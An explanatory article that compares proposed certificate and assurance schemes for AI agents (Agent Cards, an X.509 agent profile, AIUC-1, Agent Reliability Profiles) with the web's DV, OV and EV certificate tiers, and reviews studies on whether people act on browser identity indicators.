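# Certifying AI agent behavior and the lesson of extended validation certificates

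## What certificates claim and who relies on them

A digital certificate is a signed statement in which an issuer vouches for something about another party, the holder. It helps strangers decide whether to deal with the holder, who usually pays for it. Websites have used certificates since the 1990s. Companies and standards writers now propose them for AI agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf through tools, accounts or other software. Some of the proposals sort agents into graded tiers. If an agent presents a "level 3" certificate, what does the recipient learn that should change its decision?

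A recipient can conclude very little from the number alone. Its meaning depends on what the issuer checked before granting it, whether those checks address the risk the recipient runs, and how easily an untrustworthy agent could have obtained the same one. The web has had a graded scheme of this kind, with public and very detailed rules, for nearly two decades. Its tiers, from least to most identity checking, are domain validation (DV), organization validation (OV) and extended validation (EV).

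### How a website certificate works

A website's operator generates a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers, then keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Whoever has the public key can check a signature made with the private key but cannot forge one. A public key doesn't include a name, so a visitor who receives one from a site that looks like a bank needs a certificate to tell whose key it is. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rulebook that certificate issuers and browser makers write together, defines a certificate as a document in which the issuer's digital signature joins a public key to an identity.

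To get a certificate, the operator sends the public key and the site's domain name to an issuer, called a certificate authority (CA) in the case of websites. The CA must confirm that the operator controls the domain. Under one permitted method, it gives the operator a random value to place in the domain's DNS record. This record is the domain's entry in the internet's directory of names, and only someone in control of the domain should be able to edit it. The CA looks for the value from several points on the network, which makes it harder for an attacker who has hijacked one route to fool the CA. If the value is there, the CA uses its private key to sign a document containing the domain name, the operator's public key and an expiry date.

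That signature is useful only to software that already trusts the CA. Browsers come with a built-in list of trusted root certificates, as the certificate authority SSL.com explains in *Browsers and Certificate Validation*, and each browser or operating system vendor runs a "root program" to decide which CAs belong on its list. CAs guard their root keys closely, so a CA normally uses its root key to sign an intermediate certificate and the intermediate's key to sign the website's certificate. The browser follows these signatures up from the website's certificate until it reaches a root on its list. The documentation of the monitoring tool CertMonitor, in *Certificates & PKI*, calls this series of certificates a chain of trust.

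When a browser connects, the server sends its certificate with any intermediate certificates, and proves with a fresh signature that it holds the matching private key. An impostor who copies the certificate can't produce this signature, because the certificate contains only the public key. CertMonitor's *How TLS & HTTPS Work* lists what the browser then checks: whether the certificate is for this hostname, whether it has expired, whether a trusted CA issued it and whether the chain is intact. The browser can verify the signatures on the certificates without contacting the CA, according to developer documentation from the identity company Okta. If any check fails, the browser warns the visitor; otherwise, the browser and server encrypt the data they exchange from then on.

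A statement that was true when the CA signed it can become false later, for instance if a thief copies the private key or the domain changes hands. On the web, the CA can revoke the certificate, which means withdrawing it early and publishing the fact. Certificates also expire, which limits how long a false statement can remain valid. Since 15 March 2026 the CA/Browser Forum has capped the validity of website certificates at 200 days, and the cap will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

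### What DV, OV and EV verify

Certificate tiers differ in what the CA verifies about the applicant before signing, as the software vendor Evertrust notes in *DV vs OV vs EV*. A more expensive certificate does not encrypt any better.

For a DV certificate, the CA verifies only that the applicant controls the domain. The certificate contains no company name. A fraudster who registers a misspelled version of a bank's address does control that address, so a DV certificate for it can be accurate.

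For an OV certificate the CA also verifies the organization's name and address. It may consult a government agency or a reliable third-party database, visit the site, or accept a letter from someone such as a lawyer or accountant. It can accept a utility bill as proof of the address, but not of the identity. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements*, the CA also contacts the organization to confirm that the person requesting the certificate is authorized to request it.

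EV goes much further. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026), the CA must establish that the applicant legally exists, is physically present at a business address and conducts business. It must also verify domain control, a reliable way of reaching the organization, and the name, title and authority of the people who sign the contract and approve the request. For a company, the CA checks the official register to confirm that the legal name matches and that the company is not listed as inactive. For a partnership or sole proprietorship, a principal must appear in person before a notary, lawyer, accountant or CA employee, or before the registration agency if its procedure is good enough. A principal who appears before one of the CA's validators must bring photo identification and at least two other documents, one of them from a financial institution. *The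 Web's Identity Crisis*, a Google study by Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), reports that the process takes days or weeks and that domain owners pay a premium for it.

The extra effort gives a CA more information about the organization, but it does not make the CA's information about the domain more recent. EV certificates are subject to the same limits as every other website certificate on how long they are valid and how long a CA may reuse an old domain check. The EV rules gave an outdated limit of 398 days for both until July 2026, when the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) replaced it with a reference to the common limits. All 19 CAs that voted were in favor, as were Apple and Mozilla.

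Software can read the tier from a numerical code inside the certificate. In the CA/Browser Forum's baseline series, the code for DV ends in 1, the code for OV ends in 2, and the code for certificates issued to individual people ends in 3. EV has a separate code. The last digit is not a level of trust, but only the rulebook makes that clear. Similarly, a "level 3" label on an agent can't be assumed to mean a higher grade without checking the rules behind it.

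The CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, in force from 13 August 2026, defines the primary purposes of EV certificates as identifying the legal entity that controls a website and enabling encrypted communication with the site. DV certificates enable encryption just as well, so legal identification is what sets EV apart. Helping to prevent phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into handing over passwords or money, is only a secondary purpose. Verified names and addresses may make it harder to use certificates in such attacks, help companies identify themselves to users, and help the police find whoever is behind a site.

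EV certificates were meant to protect against phishing by relying on visitors to notice when a site's verified legal name was missing. Browsers used to show this name beside the web address. A fake bank site would not be able to get an EV certificate in the bank's name, so a visitor might see that the name was missing and leave. Visitors also had to know the legal name, which is not always the brand. Thompson and colleagues give the example of the personal finance site mint.com, whose certificate named Intuit Inc. Browsers later dropped the display after studies found that users did not act on it.

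In its EV rules, the CA/Browser Forum says that the certificates focus only on the organization's identity and "not on the behavior of the Subject". They are not meant to assure anyone that the organization is actively doing business, complies with the law, is trustworthy, honest or reputable, or is safe to deal with. The first disclaimer is a little surprising, because the CA has to verify business activity before it issues the certificate. Evidently, checking that an organization is active on one day is a smaller commitment than vouching that it will stay active for as long as the certificate lasts.

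The CA/Browser Forum, the certificate issuers' own association, gives shoppers similar advice in its *Information for the Public*. It recommends OV as the minimum for online shops because OV gives customers more information about the business. But it warns that a certificate does not show that an organization is reputable. For an unfamiliar shop's reputation, which is what shoppers most want to know about, it refers customers to review sites such as Yelp and the Better Business Bureau.

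### Identity, capability and behavior

The proposals for agents aim to certify more than identity. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe agents as systems that plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. For example, a furniture maker might give a purchasing agent access to email, stock records and a payment account, and instruct it to keep the workshop supplied with hinges. The agent might then write to a supplier that has never heard of it, order 10,000 hinges on thirty days' credit and ask to see the supplier's confidential volume prices.

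An identity claim about this agent is a statement of who is responsible for it: the furniture maker is a registered company, and the agent acts for it. Chan and colleagues call the process behind such a claim "identity binding" and split it into authenticating a legal identity and linking that identity to the agent or its actions. OV and EV already provide much of the authentication. Linking the identity to the agent is newer, because the supplier also needs to know that the furniture maker authorized this particular agent to buy hinges on credit.

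Capability claims cover what the agent can do, such as draw on the payment account or read a contract in German. The candidates Chan and colleagues list include the tools an agent can access, its abilities after any modifications made since training, and how much autonomy its user has granted it. Autonomy belongs with capability because it determines what the agent can do without a person's approval. Chan and colleagues caution that more human oversight does not necessarily make an agent more trustworthy.

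Behavioral claims concern what the agent will or will not do. The supplier wants assurance that the agent will delete the confidential prices after the negotiation and will not obey instructions that a third party has hidden in a web page or email (prompt injection).

The wording of a claim does not always show its type. "This agent never spends more than $20,000" is a capability claim if the payment software rejects larger amounts, and an issuer can check it by examining the software and its settings. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the same sentence is a behavioral claim, and the issuer has to predict how the agent will respond to future messages, including some from people who want it to overspend. A supplier reading the certificate would want to know which type of claim it makes.

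Claims about behavior are the ones recipients would most like to have, and the hardest to support. Chan and colleagues argue that a certificate should at minimum contain only claims about what can feasibly be known, given the state of the science, and they doubt that anyone can put useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. Copies of one agent can also differ. Two companies may run the same underlying model with different tools, memories and instructions, so a certificate earned by one setup may not apply to the other. A signature can prove that an agent holds a certain key, as it does for a server, but not that the model and instructions behind the key are still the ones the issuer examined.

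"Level 3" could refer to any of these claims or a combination of them. If the levels followed the pattern of DV, OV and EV, level 3 would mean that the issuer had thoroughly investigated the furniture maker, and the supplier would learn nothing from it about how the agent handles confidential prices.

### Three kinds of relying party

A relying party is anyone who uses a certificate to decide whether to deal with its holder. The CA/Browser Forum limits the term to people and legal entities, and excludes browser makers whose software only displays the information. For agent certificates, the term must also cover programs, because a program may well make the decision.

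A consumer who lets a shopping agent use a credit card might see a badge in an app for a second or two, without knowing who awarded it or for what. Only the presence or absence of the badge can affect the consumer's choice, and only if the consumer notices it.

For a professional buyer, the grade matters less than the report behind it. Before the hinge supplier lets purchasing agents into its ordering system, a manager there may ask for the issuer's full findings, including which version of the agent was tested, when, on what tasks and with what exceptions. The manager has time and some expertise, and can ask questions.

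A program relies on a certificate by applying a rule. For example, the supplier's order system might extend credit to any agent whose certificate is valid, comes from an approved issuer and shows level 3 or higher. The system will never overlook the mark, but it also won't check whether the mark means what whoever wrote the rule thought it meant.

Website certificates have served two of these parties, programs and consumers. The browser checks the hostname, expiry date and issuer on every connection and warns the visitor when something is wrong. Consumers had to notice the difference between DV and EV themselves. A finding that people ignored the EV display is therefore evidence about how consumers respond to badges, and it does not necessarily apply to a manager who reads a report or an order system that follows a rule.

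### When a certificate informs

A certificate informs a relying party if it is accurate, separates better holders from worse ones, and improves the party's decision.

A certificate is accurate if its claim is true when the relying party uses it, not just on the day of issue. An accurate certificate can still be useless, like the DV certificate for the misspelled bank address.

Separation depends on which agents hold the certificate. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar purchasing agents approach the hinge supplier in a year, and 50 of them are bad, meaning they place orders that nobody will pay for. If 80% of the good agents and 80% of the bad ones have level 3 certificates, the certified group contains 760 good agents and 40 bad ones. Bad agents make up 5% of that group, the same as their share of all 1,000, so the certificate doesn't help the supplier tell good agents from bad ones, even if every certificate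 is accurate. If only 4 of the 50 bad agents get certified, while 760 good ones still do, the bad agents' share of the certified group drops to about 0.5%.

Whether that drop changes a decision depends on the stakes. Suppose an order earns the supplier $30 if the customer pays and costs it $970 if the customer defaults. Filling the order makes sense only if the risk of default is below 3%, so the supplier should refuse everyone without the certificate but can safely serve certified agents with it. If a default costs only $70, the break-even risk rises to 30%. Just under 20% of the uncertified agents would default, so the supplier should fill every order and can ignore the certificate. A recipient can also ignore the certificate if it has an easy check of its own. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who receives code from an agent may be able to verify it with software, whatever is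 known about the agent's general reliability. The hinge supplier could ask for payment in advance.

A certificate can also make a decision worse. Chan and colleagues warn of a false sense of security where meaningful guarantees about behavior are not technically possible. A certificate can mislead even when the issuer has made no mistake. If a supplier takes "level 3" for a judgment of creditworthiness and skips its usual credit check, it is worse off than if the agent had no certificate.

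## What proposed certificates for AI agents would assert

The hinge supplier could ask the furniture maker what its agent can do and how it behaves, but Chan and colleagues argue that a stranger often can't tell whether the answer is true. AI systems are difficult to evaluate, and experiments can mislead in subtle ways. Auditing the companies that develop or host agents helps, but it may achieve little if many users modify agents and run them on their own. Chan and colleagues therefore propose certificates for individual running copies of an agent, along with tools for issuing, verifying and revoking them.

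The proposed certificates are meant to do more than reassure the supplier. If businesses prefer agents certified as deleting confidential data, developers have a reason to build such agents and users have a reason to choose them. A certificate could also help after something goes wrong. If an auditor certifies that hidden instructions in an email took over the purchasing agent, the furniture maker has evidence to support cancelling the order.

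Chan and colleagues think demand could be high in government and in regulated fields such as health, where software often already has to meet quality standards. Some claims would be awkward to certify because the issuer would need to read private records of what the agent did. Chan and colleagues leave open who should make each claim, how a recipient can match a certificate to the agent it is dealing with, and when an issuer should revoke a certificate. Companies and standards writers have proposed schemes that differ widely on these questions.

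### Agent Cards and identity products

The cheapest scheme needs no outside issuer. An agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, which describes the agent and may list its capabilities, tools and permissions. Google's A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, uses signatures to protect these cards. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources on how to identify agents, finds that the signatures provide only integrity, and that A2A leaves identity and authorization to other protocols. The hinge supplier can therefore check that nobody has altered the card since the operator signed it, but the signature doesn't show that the agent has a listed capability, such as "reads contracts in German".

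A card can also go out of date quickly. Otsuka and colleagues describe an agent's identity as its configuration, which includes its instructions, the tools it may use and the credentials it holds. The operator can change any of these at any time, and an attacker can inject new instructions or steal the credentials without altering the underlying model.

Several companies sell stronger proof of identity. HashiCorp's Vault, a system for managing passwords and keys, can issue short-lived identities to running programs. Vouched sells a "Know Your Agent" service modeled on the identity checks banks run on their customers. HUMAN Security instead helps the recipient judge whether an agent is legitimate or a malicious bot, based on the agent's origin and the authority behind it. Otsuka and colleagues report that these products use incompatible formats and trust different issuers. Only 21.9% of organizations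 treat agents as having their own identity, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which work like passwords for software.

These products can establish which program is running or who authorized it, but they can't show much about how it will act. Otsuka and colleagues write that an identity issued to a running program authenticates "the container and not the content".

### The X.509 agent profile

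Certificate authorities could issue agent certificates with few changes to their existing systems. In *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, Raza Sharif (2026) of CyberSecAI, a London company, proposes adding a block of information about the agent to X.509, the format that website certificates use. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed it, and the July 2026 version expires in January 2027.

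Each certificate would give the agent a "trust level" from 0 to 4, which sets the most it may do:

- Level 0 ("unknown") allows the agent to read and monitor.
- Level 1 ("registered") adds searching, summarizing and sending alerts.
- Level 2 ("verified") adds sending messages and changing records.
- Level 3 ("trusted") adds purchases, payments and other financial operations.
- Level 4 ("critical") adds deletions, software deployment and large payments, all of which a person must approve first.

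Sharif does not say how big a payment must be to count as large.

The certificate also lists "capabilities", which Sharif defines as named permissions. Before accepting a purchase, the recipient must check that the certificate has a permission covering it and a trust level of at least 3. If the list is empty, the agent may do anything its trust level allows. A careless reader could take an empty list to mean that the agent has no permissions, and Sharif advises against using one in practice.

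A separate code records how much the CA checked. The names resemble DV, OV and EV. For an Agent-Validated certificate, the CA verifies the agent's name and its link to a cryptographic key. For Organization-Agent-Validated, it also verifies the organization that operates the agent. For Extended-Agent-Validated, it performs "extended due diligence" on the agent, its operator, the organization and the operational context. Unlike the web's EV rules, Sharif's draft doesn't specify these checks, so they could differ between CAs. A fourth code, Autonomous-Agent, is for agents without a human operator.

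Suppose the furniture maker obtains an Extended-Agent-Validated certificate at trust level 3 for its purchasing agent. Under Sharif's issuing rules, the CA would verify some entries and copy others from the request:

| Entry | Value for the purchasing agent | Verified or declared |
|---|---|---|
| Agent name | hinge-buyer | Verified: the CA links the name to a key |
| Internet domain | The furniture maker's domain | Verified: the CA confirms who controls it |
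| Organization | The furniture maker's legal name | Verified: Sharif recommends the web's OV or EV procedures |
| Managing software | The platform that runs the agent | Partly verified: the CA confirms that an authorized platform made the request for the owner |
| Trust level | 3 | Declared: the issuing rules include no check |
| Capabilities | search_suppliers, negotiate, purchase | Declared: the CA checks only the format |
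| Agent class | 9 (procurement) | Declared |
| Delegation limit | 0 (may not create other agents) | Declared |
| Kill switch | An address for halting the agent | Declared: the CA need not test it |

The supplier cares most about the trust level and the capabilities, but the CA vouches for neither. Sharif explicitly says that the CA need not validate whether the capabilities are correct. The recipient and the platform (the software that manages the agent and requests its certificate) are responsible for that.

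This gap is smaller than it first appears because the owner can make a permission true by granting it, which isn't the case for an ability. If the CA has confirmed that the request came from the furniture maker, the entry "purchase" works rather like a signed letter authorizing an employee to buy. The supplier could produce the certificate if the furniture maker later denied authorizing the order. But the list also implies that the agent will do nothing else, which depends on whether the platform blocks everything outside the list, and the CA doesn't check that. The certificate also doesn't include a spending limit in dollars, a promise to pay within thirty days or a commitment to delete confidential prices.

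Sharif also says that a recipient must not trust another organization's declared trust level or capabilities unless it has explicitly configured its system to do so. The hinge supplier has never heard of the furniture maker, so it would have to decide whether to trust it before using the most informative part of the certificate.

The draft's sample certificate shows how easily the entries can conflict. It describes a procurement agent at Samsung Electronics with trust level 2 and permission to purchase and to approve purchase orders, both of which require level 3. A person might guess what the sample was meant to allow, but a program that followed Sharif's rules would have to refuse the purchase. The sample also lacks the mandatory code for how thoroughly the CA checked. These mistakes are easy to correct in an early document, but similar ones in a live system would either block legitimate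 orders or tempt someone to relax the rules.

Sharif recommends that certificates last 1 to 24 hours for an agent with a single task and 90 to 365 days for a persistent one. CAs should publish a revocation within 60 seconds, and recipients should check for one at every interaction. The kill switch is separate and signals the platform to halt the agent immediately. If the switch is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked.

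None of these measures ensures that the agent is still the one the CA dealt with. Sharif does not require a new certificate when the owner changes the model or its instructions. The "agentVersion" field gives the version of the certificate format, not of the agent. The furniture maker could replace the model behind its purchasing agent in August and keep using a certificate from July.

### AIUC-1

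The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, takes almost the opposite approach. Its certificate, AIUC-1, covers how an agent behaves and how its maker manages it, while proof of the agent's identity is optional. AIUC included the text of the standard in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

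Many of the requirements concern the company behind the agent. It must have a data policy, keep logs, review its suppliers and plan for failures. Others concern the agent itself, such as safeguards against leaking personal data, inventing facts or using tools without authorization. Some requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review. A company "may", but need not, publish agent cards and give each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically.

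AIUC illustrates the process with an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The company must show how it restricts the agent to approved tools, what limits it sets on transactions and how it records each tool use. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorized actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope. The resulting report describes the findings, any fixes and the remaining risk. A bank considering the agent decides for itself whether that risk is acceptable.

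An auditor examines the company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman, a US audit firm, was the first authorized auditor. BSI, the British standards and certification company, also audits operational controls for the scheme, and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation. Sensiba says an agent undergoes thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs that try to make it misbehave, before it can receive a certificate. According to Schellman, AIUC first helps the company fix any gaps, then tests the agent, and the audit comes last.

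The certificate is valid for 12 months, but the holder needs new technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a certified vendor of customer service agents. Getting certified typically takes 4 to 10 weeks. The quarterly tests cover harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's intended scope, invented facts, unsafe use of tools, resistance to attack and other risks specific to the agent. This is far more evidence about behavior than a CA would gather for one of Sharif's certificates.

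How much a buyer can infer from that evidence depends on what AIUC tested. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to certify, and with which tools, data flows and setting. The vendor also chooses its auditor. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which tools and model versions the audit covered, since a vague phrase such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what they use. He also suggests asking for the latest quarterly results, because in his view the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

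AIUC similarly cautions in its submission that certification ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety. A vendor's certificate cannot by itself show that a bank has configured the agent properly. AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent after its model, instructions, tools or permissions change. Its own standard requires the vendor to approve important changes and test them internally, but the next outside test could be nearly three months away.

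AIUC-1's intended relying parties are companies deciding whether to buy and deploy an agent, and its data rules focus on protecting those customers. The furniture maker could use the certificate when choosing a purchasing agent. The certificate would be less useful to the hinge supplier, which would learn that the product had passed tests, but not how the furniture maker had set it up or whether the agent writing to the supplier was really that product.

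### Agent Reliability Profiles

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the configuration problem by making each claim about one deployed agent. A deployment includes the model, its instructions and surrounding software, its tools, its credentials and the company accountable for it. The same product with different credentials is a different deployment and needs its own profile. The paper is a working draft from a group that includes staff of the nonprofit MLCommons and a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

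A profile does not claim that an agent is reliable in general. It claims that a deployment *D* functions reliably within a stated boundary, which Hsu and colleagues write as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*).

*T* is the autonomy tier, from T0 for a system that can only read or suggest to T4 for one that acts without approval at the time of action. *O* is the operational design domain, the task and circumstances the agent is intended for. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the types of action the agent may and may not take, chosen from twelve classes that range from reading data to creating other agents. *C* is the set of controls on the agent, such as spending caps, approval steps and logs. The five symbols describe four axes because *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ share one.

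Hsu and colleagues wrote their categories for finance and expect other fields to need their own descriptions of the domain. In the hinge example, for instance, the furniture maker might place its agent at T2, where a person approves every material action, and define the domain as buying standard fittings for one workshop. The agent may read stock records, write to suppliers and place orders that can still be cancelled, but it may not move money or grant access to other agents. The controls are a manager's approval of each message and order, a spending cap in the ordering software and a complete log.

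Each part of this claim can be tested and shown to be false. The domain claim is false if someone asks the agent to buy a delivery van and it proceeds. The action claim is false if the agent's credentials would allow a bank transfer, even if it has never made one. The control claim is false if the spending cap exists in a policy document but not in the running software. The first is a test of behavior, and the other two are checks on capability.

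The autonomy claim depends on how the manager uses the agent as well as on its software. Hsu and colleagues would accept T2 only if the approval records show that the manager takes time over decisions and sometimes edits or rejects what the agent proposes. If the manager approves everything without thinking, they would classify the agent as T3, whatever its settings. They also suggest testing whether the manager catches incorrect but harmless proposals, which would be blocked before taking effect.

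Each profile includes "floors", conditions the agent must meet before anyone can issue the profile, so good average performance cannot make up for a serious failure. In the paper's example of an agent that reviews suspicious bank transactions, one floor is that the agent must not invent facts in a report.

The evidence behind a profile comes at three levels:

- **Level 1, Asserted:** The company compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs a test. Hsu and colleagues summarize the claim as "This is what we believe we have deployed".
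- **Level 2, Validated:** The company tests the agent in its own environment. It may claim that no critical control failed under the conditions it tested.
- **Level 3, Verified:** A qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs a report.

A company can reach different levels on different axes, but the overall level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor verifies the hinge agent's domain, actions and controls while the furniture maker only asserts its autonomy tier, the profile is at level 1 overall, though the individual results remain visible. This rule prevents a company from using a thorough test of one property to make the whole agent look well tested. To compare agents from different companies, Hsu and colleagues propose a separate benchmark in a shared environment with hidden test cases. Results on this benchmark would not raise the level.

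A profile applies only while the agent stays inside its boundary. Changes that would ordinarily void it include moving the agent to a new domain, allowing it more consequential actions, removing an important control, giving it new ways to delegate work, and altering the model or surrounding software in a way that could change the behavior tested. Both worked examples in the paper are valid for one month, or until a material change if that comes first. When agents rely on controls in a shared platform, a breach of the platform's own limits voids all their profiles.

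The furniture maker that replaced its model in August would therefore have to suspend its profile and test the agent again. This requirement makes the claim more accurate but more expensive to maintain, and someone has to notice each relevant change. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that risk remains between observations. They have not decided who would qualify as an independent assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest, so level 3 is still largely a plan.

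A profile also doesn't prove which agent is contacting the supplier. Hsu and colleagues leave that to a separate identity credential, which could refer to the profile. In principle, one of Sharif's certificates could establish whose agent it is, and a profile could supply evidence about the agent's limits and behavior. The supplier would still need proof that the running software matched the deployment described in the profile, which attestation is meant to provide.

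### Two meanings of "tier"

A higher tier of website certificate means that the CA checked more. Hsu and colleagues' assurance levels work the same way. An agent moves from level 2 to level 3 when someone independent tests it, even if its abilities have not changed. Their autonomy tiers measure how independently the agent works. An agent moves from T2 to T3 when it starts handling a whole task and asks a person for help only when it is uncertain or a defined hazard arises.

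Sharif's trust levels also mainly describe authority. An agent at level 3 may spend money, but the CA need not have investigated it any more closely than an agent at level 0. The labels add to the confusion because the two proposals use "verified" differently. Sharif uses it for level 2, where an agent may change records but not make purchases. Hsu and colleagues use it for level 3, where an agent has passed independent tests but might have permission only to read.

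A recipient should treat the two scales differently. More checking justifies more confidence. More authority shows the supplier that the owner allows the agent to place the order, but it also lets the agent do more damage if it malfunctions or someone hijacks it. A sensible rule would require enough authority to cover the action and enough checking for the risk involved.

If the supplier's order system applied its "level 3 or higher" rule to Sharif's trust levels, it would extend credit to agents because their owners let them spend money. Sharif's verification steps would not prevent this mistake, because they include checking the trust level and capabilities but not the code for how thoroughly the CA investigated. A program could follow every step and still treat Agent-Validated and Extended-Agent-Validated certificates alike.

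The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Identity | Capability | Behavior | Validity | Meaning of a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | Operator declares it | Operator declares it | No independent evidence | Operator decides | No levels |
| X.509 agent profile | CA checks it | Owner's platform declares permissions; CA checks only the format | No claim that the CA tests | Hours to 365 days | Trust level: more authority. Validation policy: more checking |
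| AIUC-1 | Optional | Auditor reviews limits on tools and data; AIUC tests use of tools | AIUC tests it at least every three months | 12 months | No levels |
| Agent Reliability Profile | Names the deployment and its owner; a separate credential must identify the running agent | Company documents it at level 1 and tests it at level 2; independent assessor tests it at level 3 | No tests at level 1; company tests it at level 2, independent assessor at level 3 | One month in the examples, less after a material change | Autonomy tier: more authority. Assurance level: more checking |

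## Experiments on whether people act on certificate indicators

A badge on an agent can help consumers only if they notice it and act on it. Between 2006 and 2022, researchers ran experiments on how people respond to similar marks in web browsers.

Several of these experiments removed the EV indicator, because a phishing victim would see a familiar page without it. To benefit from EV, the victim has to remember that the company's name usually appears, notice that it is missing and decide not to enter a password.

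### Early laboratory studies

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators*, tested signs older than EV on 67 customers of a single bank, most of them students. The participants ran simple errands on the bank's website, such as looking up the date of their last statement. Over three successive logins, the researchers gave them increasingly obvious clues that the site might be fake:

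- They removed "https" and the padlock, the browser's signs of an encrypted connection. All 63 participants whose responses they could verify entered their passwords.
- They removed a picture that the bank showed each customer as proof that the site was genuine. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it. A maintenance notice appeared instead, with the word "maintenance" misspelled. Of 60 participants, 58 logged in.
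- They replaced the password page with a full-page browser warning that recommended leaving. Of 57 participants, 27 stopped and 30 logged in anyway.

The warning stopped far more people than the missing signs did, but the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to the warning itself. Everyone saw the clues in the same order, so suspicion may have built up before the warning appeared, and few participants had seen that kind of warning before.

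Schechter and colleagues also varied who bore the risk by having some participants use their own bank accounts and others play a doctor with a test account. Of the role players, 22 of 35 ignored all three clues, compared with 8 of 22 people using their own accounts. Role-playing studies may therefore make people look more careless than they are. Yet 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts logged in when their picture was missing. *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images*, a larger online study in which 482 people used a simulated bank over several days, found that 73% logged in without the picture.

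Internet Explorer 7 was the first browser to mark EV certificates with a special display, a green address bar. *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) reports a September 2006 test of this display on 27 people in three groups. One group saw the green bar and read the browser's help file about it, another saw the bar without explanation, and a control group never saw it. Everyone logged in to the genuine sites of PayPal and Bank of the West, then judged whether each of 12 sites was real or fake.

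Some of the fakes had lookalike addresses, such as bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. Others used a "picture-in-picture" attack, in which the web page shows an imitation browser window with a reassuring address bar. The green bar did not help people identify either attack, and 63% of participants accepted the picture-in-picture pages as real. Only three people caught every fake window, two because a browser feature they tried to use didn't work and the third because they refused to trust any pop-up. Another participant opened a fake site's certificate details but still accepted the site, because the font used for the details left no gap between the two v's.

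People who had read the help file were more likely to accept both real and fake pages as legitimate. The file also described the browser's phishing warnings, and several readers concluded that every fake page would trigger one, so they ignored the missing green bar when no warning appeared. None of the people who saw the bar without an explanation reported using its color.

A study of 27 people could easily miss a modest benefit. But Jackson and colleagues had told all the participants to look for fakes, which should have made the indicator more useful than it would be in ordinary browsing. They therefore regard their results as an upper bound on its effectiveness.

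### A graded indicator

The early indicators might have failed because they were too easy to miss. *An Evaluation of New Browser Indicators for Extended Validation Certificates* (Sobey, 2008) tested this explanation with 28 people and an eye tracker. A test version of Firefox 3 put its identity information behind a small, 20-pixel-square icon to the left of the address. Sobey replaced the icon with a much wider button labeled "Identity Confidence" and three green lights. One light meant no recognized certificate, two meant an ordinary certificate and three meant EV.

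Participants looked up prices in seven made-up computer shops and rated, from 1 to 10, how willing they would be to buy from each with their own credit card. Nobody noticed the original icon, but fifteen people noticed the redesigned button. The eye tracker confirmed that they had looked at it for about a second at a time. Only three used it in their decisions, and nobody clicked on it. One person who ignored it explained, "I just assumed all of the web sites were the same."

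People who paid attention to security indicators seem to have distinguished shops with a certificate from shops without one, but not ordinary certificates from EV. Eleven participants looked regularly at the button, the padlock or "https". On average, they rated shops without a certificate 3.41, shops with an ordinary one 5.50 and shops with EV 5.95. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Even among the three people who used the lights, only one gave clearly different ratings to an ordinary certificate (4) and EV (10) in the redesigned browser.

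Those three people understandably took more green lights to mean that a site deserved more trust. The lights showed only how thoroughly someone had checked the site's identity, so a shop with three lights could still sell broken computers.

After the test, Sobey pointed out both designs and asked which one participants would want at home. Twenty-two of the 28 chose the redesigned button, including many who had never used it to make a decision. A survey that asked only about preferences would have made the button look like a success. In practice, 20 participants judged the shops by how professional they looked, an appearance that a fraudster can copy.

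### The Chrome field experiment

In January 2019 Google tested the EV indicator on people during ordinary web browsing. Thompson and colleagues report that Chrome randomly selected 1% of users of its standard release to see a padlock without the company name, and another 1% to keep the full indicator as a control group. Over two weeks, both groups visited the same genuine EV sites. The main analysis covered millions of installations in each group.

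If users relied on the name, some of those who lost it should have become more cautious. They might have left the site, held back from submitting a form or declined to let the browser fill in a credit card number. Thompson and colleagues measured these behaviors and several others:

| Behavior on EV sites | With indicator | Without indicator | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
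|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% | +0.04 (−0.30 to +0.37) |
| Accepted a suggestion to fill in card details | 55.52% | 55.91% | +0.39 (−1.21 to +1.99) |
| Started a download | 3.77% | 3.44% | −0.33 (−1.05 to +0.38) |
| Left by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.03) |
| Opened the Page Info panel | 0.25% | 0.02% | −0.23 (−0.24 to −0.22) |

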